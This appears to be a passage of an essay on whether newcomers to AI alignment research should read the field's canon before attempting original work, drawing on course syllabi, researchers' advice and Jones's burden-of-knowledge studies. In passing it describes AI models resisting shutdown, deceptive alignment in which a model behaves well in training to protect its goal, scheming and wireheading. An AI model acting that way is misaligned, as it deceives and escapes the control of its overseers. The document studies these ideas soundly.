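# Does reading the alignment canon help or hamper new ideas? Evidence from the burden of knowledge and outsider advantage in science

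## The alignment canon, the burden of knowledge and the outsider: the terms of the question

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) define the field more loosely, as the study of how to ensure that AI benefits humans. They collected the field's writings up to the middle of 2022 and found that output had grown from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to more than 400. Their count covers preprints and posts on the Alignment Forum, a curated website where researchers publish and discuss ideas. Researchers had not agreed on how to divide the field, so the team used an algorithm to group the texts by similarity. They labelled the five resulting clusters alignment foundations, value alignment, agent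 alignment, tool alignment (the standard example of a "tool" being a large language model) and AI governance.

*Conceptual alignment research* mainly uses argument and mathematics to work out what the alignment problem is and which approaches could solve it. *Empirical alignment research* tests alignment methods or hypotheses by experiments on models. Researchers have studied the shutdown problem in both ways. In "Corrigibility" (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues asked which utility function, the numerical score that an idealised agent maximises, would give an agent no incentive either to stop its operators from switching it off or to cause the shutdown itself. An experimenter might instead give a language model a task, announce a shutdown partway through and record whether the model interferes. Empirical researchers also study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow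 antisocial task shows deception or shutdown resistance in situations the training never covered. *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, part of an online survey of research agendas, counts 17 papers on the subject. Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work appears mostly on the Alignment Forum and applied work mostly as preprints. The two kinds of research have at times been taught separately too. The notice for the *Intro to ML Safety* virtual program, an older eight-week course, promised empirical research "rather than conceptual work" and little overlap with another introductory course of the time. The difference matters for any argument about reading, because a failed experiment corrects researchers whatever they have read, while a flawed conceptual argument can survive until somebody who knows the earlier arguments comes across it.

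### What the canon contains

Newcomers to alignment are told to learn the standard texts and also not to absorb their assumptions, which is hard to do at the same time. These texts, the *alignment canon*, are the papers, books, forum posts and course readings that alignment researchers commonly expect one another to know. There is no official list, and people in different parts of the field would include different texts.

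The oldest part of the canon consists of books and "sequences", which are series of linked forum posts. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and AI, known as the Sequences, date from the late 2000s. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that agents with very different goals would still tend to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Later authors either build on these two claims or attack them. "Embedded Agency" (2018), a sequence by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, is about what happens to theories of rational choice when the agent is part of the world it reasons about.

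The founding papers include "Corrigibility" and "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (2019). In the second, Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training can produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, and that this goal may differ from the one that training rewarded. They called such a network a "mesa-optimiser", and used "deceptive alignment" for the case in which it behaves well during training only so that training won't change its goal.

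A researcher who came to the field through machine learning might name quite different works. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a study of how AI researchers think about value, uses four "canonical" papers, which its team chose by their own judgement and by citation counts above 1,000. The four papers date from 2017 to 2022, are all about training, and include none of the forum classics. One introduced deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, which trains a system on the choices people make when comparing its outputs. The other three are about language models that follow instructions or act as helpful assistants.

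Introductory courses mix the two traditions. BlueDot Impact, which has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, teaches a free course called *Technical AI Safety*. The required readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* include "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" and "Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking", while "What failure looks like", a much-discussed forum essay by Paul Christiano, is optional. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* covers the shutdown problem empirically, through a reading on whether models that resist shutdown show self-preservation or merely received ambiguous instructions. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the student group MAIA runs an eight-week reading group. The summer programme, MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), covers topics from reward misspecification to tort law. MAIA's *Week 3* still lists "mesa-optimization" and "deceptive alignment"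 among the concepts participants should be able to describe.

So a newcomer can adopt the 2019 paper's framing without reading it. That makes exposure to the canon hard to measure, since someone who has not read Hubinger may have learned the idea from a video or a course discussion.

The canon also contains a lot of disagreement. Students in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* read an introduction to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs, together with an essay called "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability". A more advanced BlueDot list, *Further Understanding the Alignment Problem*, pairs Yudkowsky's "AGI ruin" with Christiano's reply, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". Any harm from reading the canon is therefore more likely to come from readers adopting the same questions than from their all adopting the same opinions.

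### How long it takes to read

*Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), the syllabus of an introductory fellowship, gives a time in minutes for most items, so the reading time can be estimated. The sums below count only reading, not discussion.

| Week | Topic | Core (min) | Further (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Badly specified rewards, human feedback, deception | 90 | 70 |
| 2 | Goals that generalise in unintended ways | 60 | 80 |
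| 3 | The course of AI progress, and stories of how it goes wrong | 70 | 30 |
| 4 | Mechanistic interpretability | 95 | 130 |
| 5 | Control: safe use of models that may work against their overseers | 60 | 90 |
| 6 | Scalable oversight: supervising work too hard for people to check | 65 | 110 |
| 7 | Red teaming: deliberate attempts to make models misbehave | 60 | 105 |
| 8 | Policy, model evaluations and careers | 75 | 70 |
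| | **Total** | **575** | **685** |

The core readings take 9 hours 35 minutes. At 250 words a minute, a common figure for ordinary prose, that is about 144,000 words, the length of a longish book. The further readings bring the total to 21 hours, and an optional introduction to machine learning adds another 2 hours 35 minutes. These figures are slightly low because several items have no listed time. No dated core reading is older than 2017. *Superintelligence*, "Corrigibility" and "Risks from Learned Optimization" are all missing. Only one of the four highly cited papers on value alignment is in the core, as a blog post.

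Other lists take a similar amount of time. Participants in the current BlueDot Impact course spend two to three hours on reading and writing in each of six units, or 12 to 18 hours in total. Redwood Research, a group known for its work on control, has published the *AI Futurism Reading List* it used with its own fellows. The core material covers four weeks at under eight hours each, or under 32 hours in total. The list's compiler chose readings that cover concepts colleagues regularly use, and advises readers to consider whether they agree with them.

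An introductory course, though, teaches only the vocabulary. To judge whether an idea in alignment foundations is new, a reader has to know what others have tried there, and Kirchner and colleagues put 988 articles in that cluster in 2022. Assuming half an hour for each, which is probably too low for the mathematical posts, reading them would take 494 hours, or about twelve working weeks. The full collection is much larger than the canon, since it includes 28,252 posts from the general forum LessWrong and 1,000 physics papers used for comparison. It runs to 53.5 million words, which would take about 3,570 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

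Skipping the introductory canon saves a newcomer about a week, which is trivial beside a doctorate, so any good case for skipping it has to rest on how the reading affects a person's thinking. Anyone who says newcomers must read to avoid repeating old work has to mean the hundreds of hours of reading, since ten hours won't tell them what is in the 988 articles.

### Two ideas that pull apart

The *knowledge frontier* is the point in a field beyond which a contribution is new. The *burden of knowledge* is what a person must learn to reach the frontier, and this burden grows with each generation of researchers as knowledge accumulates. The economist Benjamin Jones, who named the idea, found evidence of it in the rising age at which American inventors make their first invention. A person who starts work before reaching the frontier risks *duplication*, which means repeating, usually unknowingly,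 an idea that someone has already proposed or refuted.

Outsider advantage is the claim that people trained in other fields sometimes solve problems that a field's own specialists have failed to solve. Some results of open problem-solving contests suggest this. Researchers measure the *expertise distance* between a problem and the solver's own field. One common explanation for the advantage is that the outsider brings a method nobody in the field knows. The other is that the specialists suffer from *fixation*, the tendency of a known solution to block the search for a better one, which psychologists also call mental set or the Einstellung effect.

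The first explanation is consistent with the burden of knowledge. An outsider with a useful method from statistics or biology loses nothing by also reading the alignment canon, and will waste less time duplicating earlier work. Outsider advantage conflicts with the burden of knowledge only if it comes from avoiding fixation, because then reading the canon itself hampers new ideas.

Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a newcomer who has read nothing produces twenty ideas, sixteen old and four new. Suppose the same person, after reading, produces only ten, recognises seven as old and keeps the other three. The field loses one new idea, but someone else, in alignment often a senior researcher with little time, no longer has to sort four new ideas from sixteen old ones. Which outcome is better depends on how strong fixation is, how common duplication is and who does the sorting.

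### Four things that "outsider" can mean

In everyday use, "outsider" can mean at least four things: someone who knows nothing about the field, someone who knows another field deeply, someone socially distant from the field's leaders, or someone who is just young. Only the first has to do with not reading the field's literature.

A person can have some of the four without the others. An economist who spends a month reading the canon is no longer ignorant of it but still comes from another field. A student who has finished an introductory course has done the reading but is still young and far from the leaders. A professor of machine learning may never have opened the Alignment Forum, yet has as much standing as anyone there. BlueDot Impact addresses its course to a similar mix of people: researchers with backgrounds in machine learning, computer science or mathematics who have not yet surveyed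 safety work, software engineers, and people early in their careers. The evidence requires stricter definitions, in which an *outsider* is someone trained in another field who works on this field's problems, and a *novice* is someone without research expertise in any field. By these definitions, the researchers in BlueDot's audience are outsiders and many of the early-career people are novices.

Each condition could help for its own reason. Deep knowledge of another field supplies methods and analogies. Social distance removes the need to please people who hand out jobs and grants. Youth may mean more time and fewer published positions to defend. When a study reports that outsiders did well, the cause could be any of these or their not having read the literature, so the result alone isn't evidence for skipping the reading. To isolate the effect of reading, an experimenter would have to take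 people alike in training, standing and age, and assign the reading to half of them.

Alignment adds a complication because the leaders of its conceptual part also wrote much of the literature. In the alignment foundations cluster, Kirchner and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with 154 articles, Scott Garrabrant with 95 and Abram Demski with 94. Together that is 343 of 988 articles, or about 35 per cent, though the share is lower if they wrote some of them jointly. Newcomers to this part of the canon are therefore largely reading a few people, and those who then agree with them may be persuaded, fixated or deferential.

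### How studies measure success

Most large studies measure impact by counting citations. They often define a *hit* as a paper or patent among the most cited in its field and year, usually the top 5 per cent. Studies of researchers who change direction use citations to calculate the *pivot penalty*, the fall in a work's impact as its author moves further from their earlier work. Other studies look in a paper's references for an *atypical combination*, a pairing of sources rarer than chance would produce, and check whether papers with such pairings are more likely to become hits.

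This weakness matters for judging outsiders, because most later authors in a field already share its questions and vocabulary, and they cite what they can use. Anyone who works within the standard framing of a problem can immediately use a paper that accepts it, but a paper that rejects it is useful only to readers willing to change their framing, who are fewer and take longer to appear. Two equally valuable papers can therefore end up with very different citation counts, and the conforming one will tend to be ahead, especially if the count stops after a few years. The bias is a matter of degree, since some unconventional papers do become hits. But if outsiders' papers get fewer citations, we can't tell from the count alone whether the papers are worse or the audience is less receptive.

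The problem is more basic in alignment because conventional citation databases are a poor guide to work that appears as forum posts. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* used a threshold of 1,000 citations to choose papers, which yielded four on training methods and no forum posts. Votes from forum readers are another measure, but those readers are the people who know the canon best.

Contest wins avoid some of this. The organisation that posts the problem decides whether a solution works, and it has little reason to care whether the solver uses the field's vocabulary. But contest results are subject to a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because only some people or works enter the data. People choose which contests to enter, presumably those where they think they have a useful idea, and nobody counts the outsiders who looked at the problem and gave up. A contest also needs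 a problem that somebody has already stated clearly, which excludes much conceptual alignment research, where stating the problem is a large part of the work.

That leaves expert ratings, in which specialists read and score proposals. Experts are good at spotting duplication, which is an advantage over citation counts, and they can judge a forum post as readily as a paper. But they learned the subject from the canon, so if fixation affects anyone, it would affect them. They can at least check the result of an experiment on a current model, whereas their score for a proposal to align systems that do not exist yet is a forecast they cannot yet check.

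## Advice to newcomers: read first or think first

Alignment researchers who have published advice for newcomers mostly agree that beginners should do some reading, but they disagree about how much to do before first attempting research. Their answers depend largely on whether they have experiments or arguments in mind.

### A month of study, then experiments

*How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, a guide Neel Nanda last updated in September 2025, gives the most specific schedule. He allows at most one month for the basics, during which the newcomer programs a small language model, learns a handful of standard techniques and reads some papers alongside. The newcomer then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, before moving on to longer work in sprints of a week or two. Nanda thinks people with academic habits often go wrong by reading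 for months before they write any code. Once a project is under way, they can see which gaps in their knowledge matter.

Nanda also thinks newcomers needn't worry about whether their throwaway projects repeat old work. Once the projects become ambitious, he wants them to search the literature before starting, because he often sees people redo finished work and language models have made searching easy.

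Nanda also describes a harm from reading other than fixation. Interpretability goes through fads, and someone catching up from a distance may read the papers of a popular year and start on a topic that the field has since left. His most recent example is small improvements to sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features that people can interpret. He worked on some of these improvements himself. The remedy is newer reading, or a mentor who knows what people have abandoned, so this harm is not a reason to read less.

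Nanda's evidence comes from mentoring as well as his own career. He mentors in MATS, a full-time programme of several months, and reports that scholars new to the subject often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months. But he selects these scholars, they get weekly supervision, and he gives no figures for similar people who read for longer first. A conference paper is also better evidence of competence than of a new idea. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that his own rise was mostly luck, because he joined a tiny field just as it began to grow quickly.

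In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), Richard Ngo takes a similar view of a wider range of work. He advises most people who aren't yet machine learning researchers to prioritize experimental skill over the introductory alignment curriculum, though he wants everyone to know its ideas eventually. He thinks newcomers from physics and mathematics overestimate how much theory they need, since first-year university mathematics is enough to begin deep learning research. This implies that the knowledge frontier is close. In AI governance, he says someone with no background could plausibly advance knowledge of one narrow topic within six months. He is much less encouraging about conceptual work by junior researchers, and tells them to regard it as useless until it leads to code or theorems.

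Ngo also lists research directions that he thinks newcomers overrate. One is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns what a person wants by interacting with them. Stuart Russell defends this approach in *Human Compatible*. Another is John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds would settle on many of the same concepts. Newcomers presumably picked these ideas up from the canon rather than inventing them, and Ngo responds by linking to critiques, which means more reading.

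The right amount of reading probably depends on the job too. Rohin Shah (2021), in *FAQ*, a set of answers about alignment careers, separates research leads, who set agendas and typically have a doctorate, from research helpers, who carry out projects the leads propose. A helper can rely on the lead to know what has already failed, so a month of study may be plenty for a helper but far too little for someone working alone.

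### Conceptual work, where advisers disagree more

Conceptual researchers can't count on a failed experiment to show that they're wrong, as the newcomers Nanda advises can. Two conceptual researchers agree that the field has no settled framework but give different advice about reading.

John Wentworth (2021), in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, expects newcomers to read quite a lot, because they need to know which strategies have already failed and enough jargon to explain their own ideas. He suggests skimming a list of forum sequences, then going deeper into whatever is closest to what they want to work on. But he also tells people with a broad technical background to "take a stab at the problem" using knowledge that others in the field lack, as he did with economics and systems biology. He thinks beginners with the usual background tend to have ideas that others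 have already had.

Wentworth sees a further use for reading. He considers it a very promising sign if an established strategy looks obviously wrong to a newcomer in a way that a typical forum reader wouldn't notice, and newcomers can only have that reaction to strategies they have read about.

This advice comes from one career. Wentworth left a data science job in late 2018 and received his first research grant about a year later, having already written on the forum. A reviewer of his guide wished for a report from someone who had got started by following it. In the comments on the guide's LessWrong version, a 50-year-old independent alignment researcher said they had never read Yudkowsky's Sequences and didn't plan to, and recommended "Corrigibility" and broad reading beyond the forum. So it is possible to work in the field without reading that part of the canon, but one case doesn't show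 how well this usually goes.

In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (probably 2025, since commenters discuss GPT-5), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen recommends some of Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing and suggests "not reading very much more". He argues that the field has neither solved its problems nor managed to state them, so a newcomer can't learn even the questions from books.

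Benson-Tilsen warns newcomers against ignoring everyone else. Some ask what "alignment" even means because it is the easiest assumption to question, and asking it spares them from hearing what others have learned. He wants people to study other researchers' conclusions but defer to them as little as possible. He acknowledges that he has no evidence to offer for this advice, and that his credentials are about a decade spent on the problem and some mentoring with unknown success.

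### Turner's case against the canon

Benson-Tilsen's short reading list includes Yudkowsky's "AGI ruin". Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, thinks that anyone who deeply absorbs that essay's worldview will end up more confused about alignment. At least one of them is wrong about a central text, and a newcomer has little way of telling which.

When Turner finished his doctorate in 2022, he listed mistakes he had made, including studying mathematics partly to catch up with researchers he admired and assuming that he was at fault when a high-status person's claim confused him. In 2019 a colleague had suggested that he work out his own picture of the whole alignment problem, but he felt unready and preferred to read more papers first, which he later regretted. A commenter replied that Turner was being hard on himself, because most of these mistakes were normal ways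 of learning during a doctorate. They are also mainly mistakes of deference, and a less deferential student could have read the same papers.

In a memo of 2024 Turner made the stronger complaint that the texts themselves are wrong. His main example is a passage in *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that tries to maximise a reward signal. Such a system, once intelligent enough, would tend towards "wireheading", or seizing control of the signal itself. Turner objects that reward does something different in modern training. In a simplified form, the training algorithm changes a network's parameters θ according to

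Δθ ∝ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network chooses action a in situation s, and A, the "advantage", measures how much better that action turned out than expected. Reward affects A, which sets the size and direction of the change. The formula doesn't give the network the goal of obtaining reward, but the network could still acquire that goal through training. Turner thinks the best argument that it might comes from people, whose brains learn by reinforcement and who often come to care about something close to their own reward.

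He says this error led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking, and he estimates that such errors have wasted tens of thousands of hours across the field. If he is right, he lost hundreds of times as many hours to the framing as the ten or so it takes to get through an introductory reading list.

Turner also criticizes the counting argument for "scheming", another name for deceptive alignment. The argument is that training will more probably produce a schemer than an honest system, because many different goals would give a schemer a reason to behave well, while an honest system needs fairly specific ones. Turner, drawing on another critique, responds by pointing to a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. The number of functions that fit all 992 examples has about 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions give wrong answers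 on other sums. The same counting logic would predict that the network fails on new sums, but it got them right. This shows that a simple count of functions doesn't reliably predict what training will produce, though Turner acknowledges that it doesn't settle how likely scheming is.

Other researchers dispute parts of this. Evan Hubinger agreed that counting functions is invalid but said his own arguments had always counted something else, such as settings of a network's parameters. The memo appeared on the Alignment Forum as *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, where one reader pointed out in the comments that some systems do maximise reward directly, including the search component of programs like AlphaGo. Turner accepted several of the reader's points. In another reply, a commenter rejected Turner's history of the idea, arguing that researchers were already discussing systems that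 plan with a model of the world in the early 1990s.

Even if Turner is right about reward, his story gives only limited support for thinking first. Turner, whose doctoral work was in reinforcement learning theory, says that papers in the field have repeated the same phrase about maximising reward since at least the 1990s. An outsider from that field who had never read Bostrom could have arrived with the same belief. Thinking for himself hasn't kept Turner from error either. After a later series of disappointing experiments, he reported slight evidence against both shard theory, an account of how values form that he had favoured, and his own 2024 understanding of how models work.

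Ngo similarly recalls, in *Lessons from my time in effective altruism*, taking for granted several arguments about AI safety that he now thinks are false. He hadn't analysed any of them well enough to become suspicious. Two such accounts make it likely that people do absorb bad arguments from the canon, but they don't show how often this happens, because only people who absorbed a bad argument and later noticed can report it.

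### The two arguments, premise by premise

The case for reading first is strongest for conceptual work, and it can be put like this:

1. Most ideas that occur to a newcomer have occurred to someone before, and many have known flaws.
2. Without experiments, a newcomer working alone will be slow to find those flaws.
3. Newcomers who haven't read often mistake the problem, and solve an easier one.
4. Reading costs less than the wasted work, including the time of the people who have to explain what went wrong.
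5. So newcomers should read before they propose anything.

Nanda and Wentworth support the first premise from experience, though neither offers a count. The third premise is plausible for problems like the shutdown problem, where a beginner may propose an off switch without considering that a capable system might have reasons to disable it. A few hours of reading would prevent that mistake. The fourth premise is weaker, because the refutation a newcomer needs may be hard to find among hundreds of forum posts. It is more convincing when the newcomer already has an idea and searches for work that bears on it.

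The case for thinking first runs:

1. Some of the framings in a young field's central texts are wrong, and nobody knows for certain which.
2. A person who learns a framing before trying the problem finds it harder to see alternatives.
3. A person who hasn't learned it has some chance of finding a better one.
4. A better framing is worth far more to the field than one more contribution within the old one.
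5. So at least some newcomers should try the problem before they read.

Disagreements like the one over "AGI ruin" make the first premise hard to deny. The second is a claim about psychology, which experiments on fixation can test better than memoirs can. The third is doubtful because people who haven't read the canon still have framings, taken from films, news stories or a machine learning course, and these aren't necessarily better than Bostrom's.

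The two conclusions are compatible. Reading first could be right for the average newcomer while the field still gains from having a few who don't read first, provided that their rare successes are valuable enough to outweigh the duplicated work. A funder can use this by supporting both kinds of people, but it doesn't help a newcomer decide how to spend next month.

### Attempt, read, attempt again

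One compromise is to try the problem, then read, then try again. Benson-Tilsen suggests an exercise close to this, in which newcomers invent a complete proposal for safe AI, work out why it fails, and repeat this many times. They also work out why proposals from the literature fail. Nanda also has newcomers return to the papers after their projects have shown them what they lack. Neither tells them to try the problem before reading anything.

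Thinking first can help only if newcomers attempt the problem before they absorb the field's framing, which is difficult because someone must tell them what the problem is. A mentor who asks for a utility function that makes an agent indifferent to being switched off has already passed on the framing of "Corrigibility". Asking how to build a system that people can always switch off passes on much less of that framing.

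The newcomer also needs to be able to give up their first idea. Like a published solution, a person's own solution can block the search for a better one, and it is perhaps harder to set aside. Nanda warns that novices often become confident in a research direction well before they learn to stop being confident in bad ones. Writing the first attempt down privately, with a list of reasons it might fail, would at least make it less embarrassing to drop. The reading afterwards needs to include objections to that particular idea, which a fixed syllabus may not cover.

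With the compromise, though, a newcomer loses little time even if the first attempt achieves nothing. The attempt takes one to five days, the length of Nanda's small projects, and gives the newcomer specific questions to take to the texts. On present evidence, this is a reasonable bet for someone with enough technical background to make a serious attempt, but the claim that it leads to more original work is still a guess.

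A randomized trial could test whether newcomers should read first or think first. One group would read and then make two attempts at a proposal, while the other would make one attempt, read, and then make another. Both groups would spend the same hours on the same texts, so that only the order differed. Raters who didn't know the order would judge the final proposals for duplication and promise. Comparing one group's first and second attempts wouldn't be enough, because people improve with practice.

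The trial would have to be large. Suppose that 5 per cent of final proposals were new and promising when people read first, and 10 per cent when they made an attempt first. By the usual statistical standards, an experimenter would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A mentor with 50 students would expect two or three good proposals if they all read first and five if they all made an attempt first, and chance could easily produce or hide a gap that small. BlueDot Impact trains enough people to run the trial, and could do so by moving one exercise to the start of its course for half of its participants.

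## American inventors and Soviet mathematicians: what it costs to reach the frontier

Economists who study the burden of knowledge usually can't control what people read. They rely on records made for other purposes, mainly patents and publications, and a patent doesn't show what its inventor had read. So they look at how old people were when they first contributed, how widely they ranged across fields afterwards and how many colleagues they worked with, and infer from these how far away the knowledge frontier was.

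### Patents matched to birthdays

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, began with a database of American patents. It names the inventors on the 2.1 million patents from 1975 to 1999, so he could follow a person from one patent to the next. The database doesn't give their ages, so Jones got birth dates from AnyBirthday.com, a website that used public records to supply a birth date for a given name and postcode. He used a program to query it for the 224,152 inventors whose postcode appeared in the patent data, and got a single match for 56,281.

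Jones treats the age at first patent as a rough marker of the end of a person's education. The gaps between an inventor's successive patents are short and didn't lengthen over the period, which suggests that first patents didn't come later because inventions had become slower to produce. Somebody who first appears in the data in 1976, at the age of 50, may well have held patents before 1975, so Jones counted only the 6,541 people who first appeared in 1985 or later and were then between 25 and 35.

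Their average age was 31.0, and it rose by 0.66 years per decade, with a margin of error of about 0.2 years. The average rose in 29 of 36 technology categories, though the rise was statistically significant in only 12. It didn't rise among people who started after 35. The calendar year accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in age between individuals, so we can infer very little about any one career from the trend.

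Jones could use nearly all of the 2.1 million patents to study teams, because this didn't require birth dates. The mean number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period, and it rose in all 36 categories. To measure specialisation, he checked how often a solo inventor's next patent fell in a different one of the patent office's 414 classes. He left out teams because a narrow specialist can patent in many classes by joining other people's projects. Between 1975 and 1993 the chance of switching averaged 53.5 per cent, and it fell by about 6 per cent per decade, or roughly three percentage points.

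The age figures have the weakest basis. Birth dates are available for only 7.5 per cent of inventors with an American address, and these inventors aren't a random sample. Matching inventors to birth dates relied on postcodes, which patents almost never show unless the inventor still held the rights when the patent was granted, so the sample leans towards people who had at some point worked independently. The matches probably also depended on how freely each state's motor vehicle department released its records. Jones found that the age trend barely changed when he controlled for patent ownership, team size and technology. The sampled inventors' other patents also went to companies and similar organisations nearly as often as American patents generally do. These checks are reassuring, but they can't rule out differences that patent records don't capture.

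### Laureates, great inventors and an ageing population

Jones (2005), in *Age and Great Invention*, had already reported a bigger shift among the most successful people. His data cover the prizewinning research of Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics, and inventions listed in almanacs of technology. The average age at which people did such work rose by five or six years over the twentieth century, or by about eight once he adjusted for field and country of birth. Only 7 per cent of the achievements came from people aged 26 or younger, although Einstein and Dirac both made major contributions at 26.

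The trend has a rival explanation in demography. Populations aged over the century, so there were more older scientists available to make discoveries, and the average discoverer would have been older even if nothing about research had changed. Jones wrote the chance that someone of age *a* made a given discovery as

Pr(a) = pₐxₐ / Σ pₐxₐ

where pₐ is the share of the population at that age, xₐ is how productive people of that age are on average, and the sum runs over all ages. Imagine a world with only 25-year-olds and 50-year-olds, all equally productive. If there are as many of one as of the other, the average discoverer is 37.5. If there are twice as many 50-year-olds, the average is nearly 42, although no one has become any slower to start.

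After using this equation to account for the population's actual age structure, Jones estimated that great innovators became productive at about 23 at the start of the century and about 31 by its end, with no compensating gain later in life. If productive careers end at 60, they became about a fifth shorter. He also compared the innovators with athletes, whose training demands presumably don't grow because the rules of their sports stay the same. Neither baseball's most valuable players nor breakers of track and field records got older over time. Jones points out that this comparison is a weak test of demographic effects because hardly any athletes peak after 40, whatever the population's age structure.

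Demography therefore doesn't explain the delay, but causes other than the burden of knowledge still might. Later doctorates account for part of it, and universities might prolong training for reasons unrelated to how much there is to learn. When research posts are scarce, employers can demand a longer record from each candidate. Laboratories also gain from keeping skilled junior staff, and cautious funders might prefer established researchers. Jones's partial answer is that people were becoming narrower as well as studying for longer. If the frontier hadn't moved, longer study should have made them broader. But institutions that reward a long record in one speciality could produce both trends too. The patent data are weak evidence against an institutional explanation, since the age at first patent rose among both independent and company inventors, for whom academic hiring rules matter less.

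Both data sets end around 2000, when the web was still new and checking whether an idea was original often meant going to a library.

### First patents at 29, whatever the field

Jones found hardly any difference between fields in the age at which inventors start, although inventors in drugs or semiconductors should start later than inventors of furniture if deeper knowledge takes longer to learn. Among people aged 23 to 33, the average age at first patent was 29 in 31 of the 36 categories. The other columns of the table vary much more between categories.

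| Technology | Age at first patent | Inventors per patent | Chance that a lone inventor's next patent is in another category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 29.9 | 2.91 | 25% |
| Organic compounds | 29.4 | 2.57 | 32% |
| Semiconductor devices | 29.3 | 2.25 | 34% |
| Nuclear and X-rays | 29.5 | 2.08 | 50% |
| Furniture and house fixtures | 29.1 | 1.42 | 50% |
| Amusement devices | 29.5 | 1.41 | 37% |

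The last column is hard to interpret on its own, because people leave a narrow category more easily than a broad one. So Jones also measured depth directly. For each patent, he counted the full tree of patents it cites, patents those cite, and so on back to 1975. Patents with larger trees had more inventors. A tree one standard deviation larger than average went with about 0.15 extra inventors, and the effect grew steeper for the largest trees. Lone inventors whose patents had larger trees were less likely to switch class, but only by one or two percentage points. The largest effect he found for age was about a tenth of a year.

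Jones takes this as evidence that people in deep fields study a narrower part and work in larger teams, rather than studying longer. This is plausible, but the ages are similar partly because of the age window. Suppose that first patents come at an average age of 30 in one field and 34 in another, with a standard deviation of eight years in both. Among people between 23 and 33, the two averages would be only about half a year apart. A real gap of several years between drugs and furniture could therefore shrink to about the 0.8 years in the table. Jones got similar results with other windows, but any fixed window shrinks differences in this way. It also shrinks the change over time, so the true rise in starting age may be larger than 0.66 years per decade.

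### Why people would narrow down rather than study longer

Jones's model explains how starting ages could be equal even if depths are not. A would-be inventor chooses a field and then decides how much of its underlying knowledge to learn. Call the share they learn their breadth, *b*, and the total amount there is to know the field's depth, *D*. Then

cost of learning = (b × D)^ε

rate of new ideas ∝ b^β / L^σ

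where L is the number of people working in the same speciality. The exponent ε governs how quickly learning gets more expensive, and β how much a wider view helps a person to have ideas. The last term stands for duplication. The more people there are in a speciality, the more often they repeat one another's work, and the fewer new ideas each of them has.

Someone choosing breadth weighs the value of the extra ideas against the extra study. If V is what the ideas would earn at a breadth of one, they want to make V·b^β − (bD)^ε as large as possible, and that happens where

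β · V·b^β = ε · (bD)^ε

The left side is β times the person's earnings from ideas, and the right side is ε times the cost of learning. So people in every field spend the same fraction of those earnings, β/ε, on learning. (β has to be smaller than ε, or they would never stop studying.) People are also free to choose between fields. A field that takes a lot of learning for the same reward attracts fewer people, so those who enter face less duplication, and this continues until the field pays as well as the others. Since people in every field then earn the same amount and spend the same fraction of it on learning, they all learn the same amount. This means b × D is the same in every field, so people in a field that is twice as deep are half as broad.

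If a field's depth doubles while each person's total learning stays fixed, each person's breadth halves. With an illustrative β of 0.5, each person then has ideas at 0.5^0.5, or 71 per cent, of the old rate, provided that the number of people in the field doesn't change. If each person used to know half of what an invention requires, covering all of it took two people and now takes four. Some people will leave the field. With σ also at 0.5, the field settles at half its former size, and each remaining person's rate returns to its old level because there is less duplication, so the field produces half as many ideas as before.

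The loss depends heavily on β, and 0.5 is only a convenient value for it. If β is 0.2, halving breadth leaves a person with 87 per cent of their ideas, but if β is 0.9, it leaves 54 per cent. β is high in work where people rarely have a good idea without seeing the whole problem, so people who specialise in such work lose many of their ideas.

Jones built the model to explain why productivity growth stayed flat during the twentieth century while the number of researchers rose enormously. This would happen if each researcher contributed less than the one before. Other economists explain the same pattern by saying that the easy discoveries were made first. The two explanations have nearly the same effect on growth in the model, so growth figures alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

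A more serious gap for the dispute about reading is that the model has no term for fixation. It assumes that learning more always produces more ideas, so the only reason to stop is the effort learning takes. Someone who thinks the alignment canon misleads its readers rejects that assumption, so evidence that inventors specialize more as the burden of knowledge grows doesn't count against their view.

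### What happened when Soviet mathematics came out

Trends over decades can have many causes, because communication, equipment and habits of authorship also changed. The collapse of the Soviet Union gave economists something closer to an experiment. Soviet mathematicians had led the world in some subfields and been ordinary in others. Their government restricted travel, foreign publication and contact with foreign colleagues, and few Western mathematicians could read Russian. Around 1990 those barriers fell, and a large body of finished mathematics reached the West within a few years.

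Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, repeat a *New York Times* story about the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis. He had been stuck for 20 years on a problem about how ordered sets become disordered, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet mathematician then told him that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Newcomers to alignment also risk missing existing work, on a smaller scale, though Diaconis had no way of reading what he had missed.

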